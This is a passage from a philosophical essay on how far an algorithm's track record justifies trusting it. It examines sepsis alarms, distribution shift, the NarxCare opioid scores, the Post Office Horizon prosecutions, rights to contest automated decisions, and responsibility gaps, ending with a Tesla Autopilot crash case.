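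Durán admits that his conditions probably don't cover every grave error. He suspects that Humphreys wants more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject an algorithm after a single grave mistake, since few experienced physicians would meet that standard.

### Acting before the first failure

Most of this advice is for people who have already seen a failure. The rerun test needs an error to repeat, and public debate about an algorithm often starts after it has harmed someone. A hospital about to switch on the sepsis alarm needs to know what to do before anything has gone wrong.

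A record without grave errors is only limited evidence that such errors are rare. If a grave error occurs with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, that is about 5%. So a hospital that has used the alarm on 1,000 babies without a grave error can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3%, which could still mean almost 300 grave errors in 100,000 babies. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would have to use the alarm on about 300,000 babies without a grave error. Both calculations assume that future babies will be like past ones.

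Conditional reliability is the most helpful part of Durán's defence here, provided someone writes the conditions down beforehand. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board thought that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its limits. Such a statement would have shown that the measuring unit did not suit the new trajectory. For the sepsis alarm, it might list the sensors, the range of birth weights and the infection rate in the tests. A physician could then see that the alarm had not been tested on babies as light as the one being treated, before it missed a case.

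The Board also recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct. A hospital can follow this advice by running a silent trial, which *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes. The model makes predictions about current patients, but the staff who treat them don't see the results. The trial can reveal an unsuitable sensor or an unusual population before anyone relies on the alarm, but not a failure that begins only when people rely on it. An alarm that had learned to follow physicians' own test orders would fail in this way.

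That possibility is realistic. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), models that used only administrative data and records of what staff did, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published performance of models with full medical records. The study covered about 42.9 million hospital stays.

### When the data change

Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. Smart and colleagues point out that oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. The dragonflies' method is reliable where the only shiny pools are water, but it fails when the surroundings change to include oil. The equivalent problem in machine learning is *distribution shift*, where the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to train or test it.

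Several kinds of change can make an algorithm's past success rate a poor guide to whether its next output is correct. The patients may change, for instance because a hospital starts admitting smaller babies. The condition may become more or less common. The link between a sign and the condition may also change, as it would if a new drug lowered the temperature of infected babies.

Moving a model to a different hospital can be enough to make it less accurate. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* describes sepsis models trained on American data and then tested on intensive care patients in Berlin. Six hours before the onset of sepsis, their area under the ROC curve, the score Wu and Zhang reported for their face classifier, was 0.11 lower in Berlin than on the American test data.

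Time can have the same effect. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate which of its more than five million primary care patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Between the first and last years of the study, the share of "high-risk" labels that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false ones rose by about 18,300. The algorithm's overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years, so monitoring that figure alone would not have revealed the decline.

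Much of the decline occurred because the share of patients who went to hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the label still went to roughly the riskiest tenth each year. If the algorithm had kept the same error rates for patients with and without these outcomes, that fall alone would have reduced the share of correct labels to about 14.9%.

This was hard to predict from the earlier record. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline before the pandemic, which changed how often people saw doctors and went to hospital. Even with hindsight, they couldn't fix the problem by removing the inputs they suspected, because a version without them declined just as much. By contrast, in a study of 1.83 million Maryland hospital records reviewed in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), models for predicting deaths stayed effective for more than a year and then slowly got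 worse. A hospital can plan for a gradual decline by retraining its model regularly, but it can't know when to schedule retraining for the next pandemic.

Hospitals can look for changes in the data before they have counted any new errors. The software in *dashi* (2026) compares successive batches of data and can reveal a sudden change, though the change may be harmless. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that indirect monitoring can miss changes that matter clinically, while direct monitoring needs patients' outcomes, which may not be readily available. For the sepsis alarm, direct monitoring would also reveal a failure only after some babies had come to harm.

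An algorithm could instead flag likely mistakes by reporting a confidence level with each answer, as language models can. This would help if the confidence levels were *calibrated*, meaning that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence were correct. A physician could then order a second test whenever confidence was low. But she still wouldn't know which tenth of the answers given with 90% confidence were wrong, and confidence levels calibrated on last year's patients may be misleading for this year's.

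*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, found that the most capable AI systems are also becoming harder to oversee.

### One mistake in every hospital

Suppose three physicians examine every baby, each misses 10% of infections, and their misses are independent. Only 2 of the 2,000 infections in 100,000 babies (0.1%) will get past all three. If the hospital instead runs three copies of the sepsis alarm on the same readings, all three will miss the same 200. Real physicians learn from the same textbooks and find some of the same cases difficult, so more than 2 infections would get past them, but they would do as badly as the three alarms only if they all missed the same infections.

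The designers of Ariane 5 included a second measuring unit so that the rocket could survive a random hardware fault. Because both units ran the same software, the second gave no protection against a design error. A colleague who acts as a backup can have the same weakness if they look only at the alarm's display.

The problem grows when many institutions buy the same product. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system from a large supplier of hospital records software, used fixed weights. A badly chosen weight would therefore have been wrong in every hospital that used the model. Epic reported that the model's area under the ROC curve was between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies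 and found a score of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Hospitals with the same model can therefore share its flaws and still see very different error rates, because their patients and records differ.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports scores from 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems, though few of the model's warnings were correct. Local training makes it less likely that every hospital will repeat the same mistake. It also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence that the model will work at another, so each hospital needs its own test.

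Sharing a system makes failures harder to foresee even if it doesn't make them more common. Suppose 100 hospitals use separate systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, one hospital a year has a fault, and the others can learn from it. If all 100 share a system with the same 1% chance, the average is still one hospital a year, but a fault affects all 100 at once. The shared system has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without a serious fault, so a decade of good results would be weak evidence that it was safe.

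Separate judgements also give people a chance to get a different answer. If one bank wrongly refuses a woman a loan, she can try another, but she will probably get the same answer if every bank uses the same score. Parents who doubt the alarm's silence would probably get the same result at another hospital with the same alarm, so they would do better to ask for a physician who examines the baby before looking at the display.

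## Finding, correcting and contesting errors

Suppose the parents get their second examination, and the physician finds an infection that the alarm had missed. To repair this error, someone has to notice it, find its cause, change the system so that it doesn't recur, and remedy the harm to the baby. A high success rate doesn't guarantee that any of this will happen. Two hospitals can have alarms that miss 10% of infections, yet one may trace every miss while the other never learns of any.

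Symons and Alvarado (2022) argue in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* that opaque systems are liable to harm people largely because their errors are so hard to correct. A prisoner can hardly appeal an automated parole decision, for instance, if nobody can tell him how the system reached it. But opacity hinders some steps of correction much more than others, and people can do a good deal to correct errors without seeing how the system works inside.

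### Repair from the outside

People can notice an error in an opaque system only by comparing its output with something else, such as a blood culture, because they can't check the steps of the calculation. That evidence may arrive too late. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made this point when it rejected a petition to exempt some radiology software from review on the grounds that radiologists readily detect changes that make the software less safe. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA replied that the truth about an individual patient may not be available until after the software has led to a misdiagnosis.

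Checking outputs at random is a slow way to find rare mistakes. Only 2 of the alarm's 933 silent results are wrong, so a ward would have to test about 467 silent cases to find one miss. It is quicker to start with the babies who turned out to be infected and check whether the alarm went off. Researchers used a similar method to check an opioid risk score from the records company Epic. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports that 2,362 patients had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and the score had flagged only 185 of them, about 8%.

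Mistakes that lead to a refusal are harder to notice. If a doctor withholds opioids because of a high score and the patient never becomes addicted, the refusal may have protected her or the score may have been wrong. A bank likewise never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan.

Opacity is most harmful when people look for the cause of an error, but logs can narrow the search if they record each baby's readings, the equipment, the version of the program and the output. Suppose a fifth of the cots have a new make of sensor, and five of the alarm's last six misses happened in those cots. If the sensor made no difference, the chance of five or more of the six happening there would be about 1 in 600. Staff could then put both makes of sensor on the same baby and see whether the alarm responds differently. Even if it did, they would still not know why the program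 mishandles the new sensor's readings.

They might not need to know that to *change the system*. The ward could go back to the old sensors, or examine every baby with a fever whether or not the alarm sounds. Changing the program itself is riskier. Ariane's engineers could have protected one variable, but a neural network has no single line that means "ignore this sensor". Its developers usually have to retrain it, which may alter its behaviour in other cases. They can check for this by running the old and new versions on the stored readings of 10,000 babies. If the new version catches five infections that the old one missed and misses three that the old one caught, it catches two more overall, but the hospital should look at the three it missed before switching.

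*Repairing the harm* depends least on understanding the program. The ward can treat the baby, tell the parents what happened and use the logs to find other babies with the same sensor. Understanding the program matters more if the hospital denies that the fault made any difference, but even then someone can often settle the question by rerunning the program with the correct reading.

All this requires access to records and permission to rerun the program. Secrecy can therefore block repair even when the program is simple.

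### The woman with two sick dogs

WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan who went to hospital in severe pain in July 2020. She has endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, and she had taken opioids for the pain for years. On her fourth day there, a staff member told her she would get no more opioids, mentioned "how high some scores are in your chart" and said she needed help for something other than pain. The hospital discharged her still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a report from NarxCare.

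NarxCare calculates three-digit scores for each person from state registries of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Kathryn's scores were high, and she had to work out why for herself. Her dogs, Bear and Moose, had prescriptions for opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, some at very high doses, and the registries list vets' prescriptions under the owner's name. Her prescriptions and the dogs' therefore looked like those of one person collecting drugs from many doctors.

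Kathryn's explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. She also took a benzodiazepine herself, a known risk when combined with opioids, and the company behind NarxCare told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score. Someone could have settled the question by recalculating her score without the dogs' prescriptions.

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* describes the overdose score as a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The formula has ten inputs and is simple enough to check by hand. The company says it shows the weights to its clients, but patients are not clients and cannot look at NarxCare directly.

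Kathryn could have challenged the registry entries. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® and Patients* tells patients that their physician can't correct a score and that they must take errors in the data to their state's programme. The process varies by state. Oregon's programme contacts the pharmacy for the patient, according to Oregon PDMP's *Patient Prescription Correction Request*. A form from the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services (2023) says that only the pharmacy or other dispenser that submitted an entry may correct it. Minnesota PMP's *Error Correction FAQ* covers animal prescriptions reported as human ones. WIRED found that some states allow no corrections at all.

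But Kathryn's entries may have been accurate. A vet had prescribed the drugs, and the registry listed them under her name, as the rules required. Some states mark such entries with a paw print on the physician's screen, but the entries can apparently still raise the owner's score. Like the prisoner whose file correctly listed his burglary, she may have had no false entries to correct, and her complaint would then be about the bad inference drawn from her record.

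To challenge the inference, she would have needed evidence about how well the score works. Angela Kilby, an economist whom WIRED interviewed, built a similar model from insurance records. Of the patients with the top 1% of its scores, only 11% had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt NarxCare's model from its published description and tested it on Californian registry data and on insurance claims, in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*. Between 1% and 32% of the patients their models flagged had the predicted outcome, compared with 75% in the company's own figures.

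The comparison is not quite fair, because the company built its model by comparing people who had died of overdoses with people who hadn't, while Wang and colleagues had to predict addiction treatment or opioid-related diagnoses. They say they can't determine the reason for the gap, which might also come from steps the company hasn't disclosed. Their results are a good reason to demand the company's data, but wouldn't have proved Kathryn's score wrong.

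Her physicians could have challenged the *decision* to cut her off. Bamboo Health says that nobody should refuse a drug based on a score alone. Ryan Ward took buprenorphine, a drug that treats opioid addiction and prevents overdoses. He tried six pharmacies in Florida without getting it. The pharmacist at a seventh saw his very high overdose score and gave him the drug anyway, because withholding it made no sense as a way to prevent an overdose. She corrected one decision, but the score remained, and other pharmacies kept refusing him.

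Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, argues that physicians often can't correct or contest a score. They can't add what they know about a patient to it, and they risk their licences if the authorities decide that they prescribe too much. So a patient like Kathryn can't turn to her physician for protection, because the physician depends on the score too. Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, adds that a score, accurate or not, can displace what a patient says about herself.

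Pozzi is right about the pressure, but Kathryn's gynaecologist could still have caught the error by asking her whether any of the prescriptions were for someone else. Asking takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the formula. If physicians are too frightened to act on the answer, a more transparent score would not help much, and the states that threaten their licences would have to change their rules.

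### The Post Office and its computer

From 1999, Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, kept the accounts of thousands of branches. It used no machine learning. If Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* gives the usual figure of over 900 wrongful convictions.

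Courts in England and Wales made these convictions easier by presuming that "a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary", as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it. Until 1999, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament abolished that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, whose conclusions were mistaken, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

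To rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly, a defendant needed evidence about it, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of that evidence. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had asked for far more of the fault records for Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, than they received.

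The faults came out in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, brought by 555 claimants. Their experts studied Fujitsu's internal records of known faults. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the others in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

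Exposing the errors therefore took logs and a comparison of many cases, which no sub-postmaster could have managed alone. Many of them remember the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. Redressing the harm has taken even longer. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefits, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's reviews of those cases were slow and still unfinished.

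Horizon had an excellent reputation in court. It came from a large supplier, thousands of branches used it every day, and judges kept accepting its figures. But judges would have accepted a faulty system's figures too, because they presumed the system was reliable without requiring any test, and defendants couldn't see the fault records. Each conviction then made the next defendant's complaint less credible. Reputation is evidence of reliability only if failures would have damaged it. Durán treats social acceptance as an indicator of reliability, but a community's trust means little if critics can't examine the system.

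Even a deserved reputation for reliability would not have been enough to show that a particular shortfall was real. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and a bug creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If thieves cause another 12, half of all shortfalls are false, although Horizon's balances are right 99.99% of the time. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes the presumption as covering whether a computer was working "at the material time". A good general record is little evidence of that when the court is looking at one of the rare balances that went wrong.

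The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposed requiring the prosecution to show that its software was reliable, with three tiers of scrutiny. DIGIT reports the government's view that the Post Office convictions came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that a new rule couldn't stop people from misleading a court. No rule guarantees honesty, but if the prosecution had been required to prove that Horizon worked, withholding the fault records would have weakened its own case rather than Misra's.

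Reform would also have drawbacks. New Law Journal points out that so many prosecutions now use computer evidence that a change could greatly affect how quickly courts finish cases. Tiers of scrutiny would help, because a court needn't examine a text message as closely as a disputed balance. By February 2026, the House of Lords had debated an amendment, and GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quoted a minister who said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". In September 2026, the Ministry still listed its call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, so the presumption is probably still the law.

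### What an explanation must contain

In the European Union, people have a legal right to some of the information that Kathryn lacked. When a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows the person affected to contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

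The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and the dispute over what it had to tell her went to the Court.

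The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

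A company can often give this kind of explanation without understanding its own model, by changing an input and running the model again. The opacity of a neural network is therefore a poor excuse for not giving one. But such explanations can mislead. Suppose either dog's prescriptions alone would have been enough to give Kathryn a high score. Removing only Bear's or only Moose's would leave the score high, so someone who tested one dog at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

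The right also applies less often than it seems to, because a physician or bank clerk usually makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Someone in Kathryn's position in Europe might be able to use that argument against a gynaecologist who relied on a score, but the parents on the ward probably couldn't use it against a physician who examined their baby and made up her own mind.

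A person can find the likely cause of an error and still be unable to correct it. Kathryn found a likely explanation by herself, but she needed someone with the power to change her record, and she was still trying to clear it when WIRED published her story.

### Do appeals help the wronged or the persistent?

One objection to appeals is that they could make decisions less accurate. Some people appeal even though the system hasn't wronged them, because they are confident or have time and a good lawyer, and reviewers may give in to them.

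This can happen. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the 100 appeal, and reviewers correct 60% of those refusals, which makes 30. The effect on accuracy then depends on the other 900 applicants:

| Rightly refused applicants who appeal | Share whom reviewers wrongly let through | Right refusals spoiled | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5% | 9 | +21 |
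| 180 | 20% | 36 | −6 |
| 450 | 10% | 45 | −15 |

Appeals make the bank more accurate if more than half of the reversals are right. The reviewers in the last row are better at spotting bad appeals than those in the row above, but they reduce the bank's accuracy more because so many undeserving applicants appeal.

The bank can find out which row it is in by checking whether the people it let through repay their loans. It has no such evidence about the others it turned away. It can improve the odds by reversing decisions only on new facts that someone can check. A vet's record, for example, would show whose drugs Bear and Moose were taking, regardless of how many times Kathryn asked.

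Even when appeals are decided accurately, the process can be unfair, because 50 of the 100 wronged applicants never appealed. Ryan Ward got his drug because he kept trying after six failures and showed the seventh pharmacist his LinkedIn page, which listed his job and advocacy work. Any patient with the same prescription was as entitled to the drug as he was, with or without a LinkedIn page.

An institution can reduce this advantage by treating a successful appeal as a sign that others may have suffered the same error. If a state found that vets' prescriptions were raising Kathryn's score, it could recalculate the score of every pet owner in the registry, including those who had never heard of NarxCare. This works less well for errors that have little in common, such as a court's failure to hear about one prisoner's circumstances. To find those errors, the state would have to pay for advocates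 or review some cases that nobody appealed.

Parliament chose the collective remedy for Horizon. The 2024 statute cleared even people who had never challenged their convictions, some of whom had given up on the courts or died. Ministers accepted that it would probably also clear a few people who had stolen, but they thought this was better than making hundreds of innocent people appeal one by one.

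## Who is accountable when a reliable algorithm is wrong

The sub-postmasters could blame the Post Office and Fujitsu, which held records of Horizon's faults while the prosecutions went on. A reliable algorithm can do harm even when no one has behaved like that. Suppose the hospital tested the sepsis alarm properly, chose the cut-off with physicians and parents, and had nurses examine every baby for whom the alarm was silent. One night the alarm misses an infection, the nurse sees nothing unusual, and the baby suffers brain damage. When the parents ask who is responsible, everyone involved can show that they did their job.

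### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines make such cases unavoidable. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. To have control, they must know the facts surrounding their action and be able to choose freely between alternatives based on those facts.

This principle gives clear answers for ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. She is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, a man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

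Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes in order to work at all. The argument runs as follows:

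1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she could know about it and control it.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine can know about and control everything it does.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias largely assumes that the machine can't be responsible. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) take a reason from Helen Nissenbaum, who compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death but doesn't intend anything.

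Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to find some way to deal with the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues instead that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. Sparrow imagines such a weapon bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks no one can fairly be held responsible, because the programmers had warned that it might attack the wrong targets, the officer who sent it didn't choose this one, and punishing the weapon is pointless when it can't suffer.

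Medicine has no equivalent rule. Some patients die of allergic reactions to drugs that nobody could have predicted, and hospitals keep using useful drugs even though no one is responsible for those deaths. Sparrow's conclusion therefore doesn't extend to the sepsis alarm unless the alarm's errors differ in some important way from these reactions.

### Responsibility for a known error rate

People can be responsible for harm without knowing whom it will affect. Suppose a man launches fireworks over a crowd, knowing that one rocket in a hundred falls back to the ground still burning. He doesn't know who will get hurt, but he is responsible if someone does. The hospital likewise knew that its alarm would miss about 2 babies in every 1,000, but not which ones. The parents can ask the hospital why it chose to take that risk.

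Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, this is "not a guarantee against errors" and so doesn't help to answer who is responsible. He is right that the figure doesn't make anyone responsible for the executive's particular wait, but the building's owner is still responsible for choosing a lift that sometimes keeps people waiting. She deserves blame only if that was a bad choice, as firing rockets over a crowd would be. Installing a lift that shortens most people's journeys probably isn't a bad choice.

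Matthias's medical example has the same problem. He describes a program that checks biopsies for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but took much less care to avoid diagnosing cancer in healthy people. Matthias says the programmer is not responsible for these false diagnoses, because preventing missed cancers was the best he could do. That excuse depends on the programmer having made a good decision rather than on his having lacked control. He decided which kind of mistake patients would suffer, and a healthy woman who spent a month believing she had cancer could reasonably ask him to explain why.

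The argument from learning also applies less to the sepsis alarm than to the lift. The alarm's program doesn't change after installation, so the hospital can test the exact version it will use. If a supplier sold an alarm that kept adapting to each ward, nobody could test its future versions in advance, but someone would still have decided to let it adapt.

Durán and Jongsma's comparison with MRI scanners supports the same reply. A radiologist who misreads a scan doesn't have to explain the physics of magnetic resonance, but she may have to explain why she didn't order another scan. Similarly, the physician on the ward can explain what she did when the alarm stayed silent, although she can fairly answer for less if she had no other information.

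Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant reject the view that responsibility requires knowledge and control in *Find the Gap* (2024). They draw on cognitive science to argue that people often don't know why they act as they do and have only limited control over their behaviour. If those limits removed responsibility, they would excuse much ordinary conduct as well as the use of machines. They prefer theories on which holding people responsible is partly a way to make them better agents. A nurse who has to explain a missed fever to a baby's parents may look more carefully next time.

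They think the real gap is vulnerability. People who hold each other responsible can hurt each other, through anger, guilt or the loss of a job, while a machine has nothing to lose. This explains why an apology on the alarm's display would not comfort the parents. The gap is less clear on the ward, where a physician and a hospital with a reputation to lose still have to face the parents. The problem would be more serious if the hospital sent the parents to a chatbot instead.

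Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible involves several practices, such as asking for reasons, criticising and penalising, and that these are flexible enough to deal with harm from new technology. Even if no one deserves blame, the parents can still ask for reasons. Tigard thinks some of these practices can even extend to machines. The hospital could correct the alarm or withdraw it, though this seems closer to repairing a lift than to holding a person responsible. His argument is more convincing when applied to the people involved with the machine, though it leaves open whether the parents will get the response they want.

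### Four gaps

What the parents want may be someone to blame, an explanation, a public inquiry or a promise that the ward will do better. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci made a similar division in 2021, separating four gaps that people had tended to run together:

| Gap | What is missing | After the missed infection |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody did anything wrong |
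| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions to the people affected | The physician can explain why the ward relied on the alarm, but not why it was silent |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify the decision to the public | The hospital can publish its tests, unless its contract with the supplier forbids this |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and act on it | Nurses examined the baby, and the hospital reviews every miss |

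Nobody is to blame for the missed infection, but that is a gap in accountability only if somebody should be. A blood culture can also miss an infection, because a small sample may contain no bacteria. When this happens to a baby, the parents have no one to blame either, and most people would call it terrible luck.

Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society shares the cost. He therefore has to explain why the same conclusion threatens morality and law when the vehicle steers itself.

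He could reply that such accidents will become much more common as machines take over people's work. But that isn't necessarily bad. Suppose that before the hospitals had the alarm, physicians missed 300 of every 2,000 infections, 60 through carelessness. The alarm misses 200, none through anyone's carelessness. The hospitals now miss 100 fewer infections. Sixty fewer families have someone to blame, but that is because there is less carelessness, which would be an odd thing to regret.

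Part of the moral accountability gap remains. A laboratory may be able to tell parents that the blood sample was too small, but nobody can tell them why the alarm missed their baby's infection. The physician can explain what the staff knew and why they trusted the alarm, but she will find it harder to answer if the parents ask whether it will happen again. If nobody knows what caused the miss, she can't promise that the alarm will catch the next similar infection, and can only offer extra examinations.

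### Many hands

More often, someone has skipped work they should have done, and it is hard to find out who. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. It is one of four barriers to accountability that she described in 1996 and that Cooper and colleagues apply to machine learning. One group may collect the data and define the task, another choose the type of model, a third train and compare versions, and a fourth monitor the product in use. Many of these groups also rely on software and partly trained models from other companies.

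Suppose five groups each made a small mistake with the sepsis alarm. One mislabelled some old records, for example, and another tested too few of the smallest babies. If each mistake raised the share of missed infections by one percentage point, the alarm would miss 15% instead of 10%. In 2,000 infections, that is 100 extra misses, or about 20 for each group. Each group could truthfully tell the parents of a baby whose infection was missed that its mistake was small and that nobody could connect it with their baby's case.

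Yet all five groups are at fault, so this isn't Matthias's gap. The parents lack information about who did what, and better documentation could supply much of it. Cooper and colleagues describe tracing harms through borrowed components as "an addressable technical challenge". They recommend auditing each stage of development, which might have found the mislabelled records before anyone trained a model on them.

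Nissenbaum's other barriers are excuses. Developers can dismiss errors as *bugs* that nobody can avoid. They can use the *computer as a scapegoat*, as if it had made the decision and they weren't responsible for it. Or a company can claim *ownership without liability* by protecting its software as a trade secret while using its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

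An algorithm's good record can become an excuse for its errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine engineers who show that their cancer detector is 94% accurate, and it performs just as well in use. It still misdiagnoses 600 of 10,000 patients, and the engineers can say in every case that the program is working as expected. If a patient complains that this doesn't justify *her* diagnosis, they can call the error a bug. If she replies that software with a bug needs fixing, they can cite the 94% accuracy again.

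Cooper and colleagues answer that the error rate results from people's decisions and is not a fixed property of the system. They cite research in which changing only the order of the training examples made a surprising difference to how well a tumour detector performed. Developers who blame a missed tumour on chance may therefore have to explain why they didn't train several versions and compare them. If they did, and 94% was the best anyone could achieve, the error rate is a fair defence against blame, though it doesn't answer a patient who asks why the hospital didn't get a second opinion.

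When responsibility is hard to trace, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice in flying such a plane by hand.

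On the ward, the nurse is the most likely crumple zone, because "the nurse missed it" is a much simpler explanation than one about labels and cut-offs. Whether that explanation is fair depends on what she could have done. If she had to examine 40 babies in an hour, she had 90 seconds for each, and the manager who planned the shift has more to explain than she does. But the person closest to an accident sometimes deserves most of the blame.

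### The crash on Card Sound Road

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to decide how to divide the fault between a driver and the company that made his car. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a parked SUV and a pedestrian, but didn't sound a warning or apply the emergency brakes. It hit the SUV, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

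McGee admitted he hadn't been looking and that driving safely was his responsibility even with Autopilot on. He also said he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned the car, he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he often dealt with them by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again. Tesla had a record of this but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. It also let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, although its manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.

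Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. Tesla's warnings to drivers could hardly count against Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the road.

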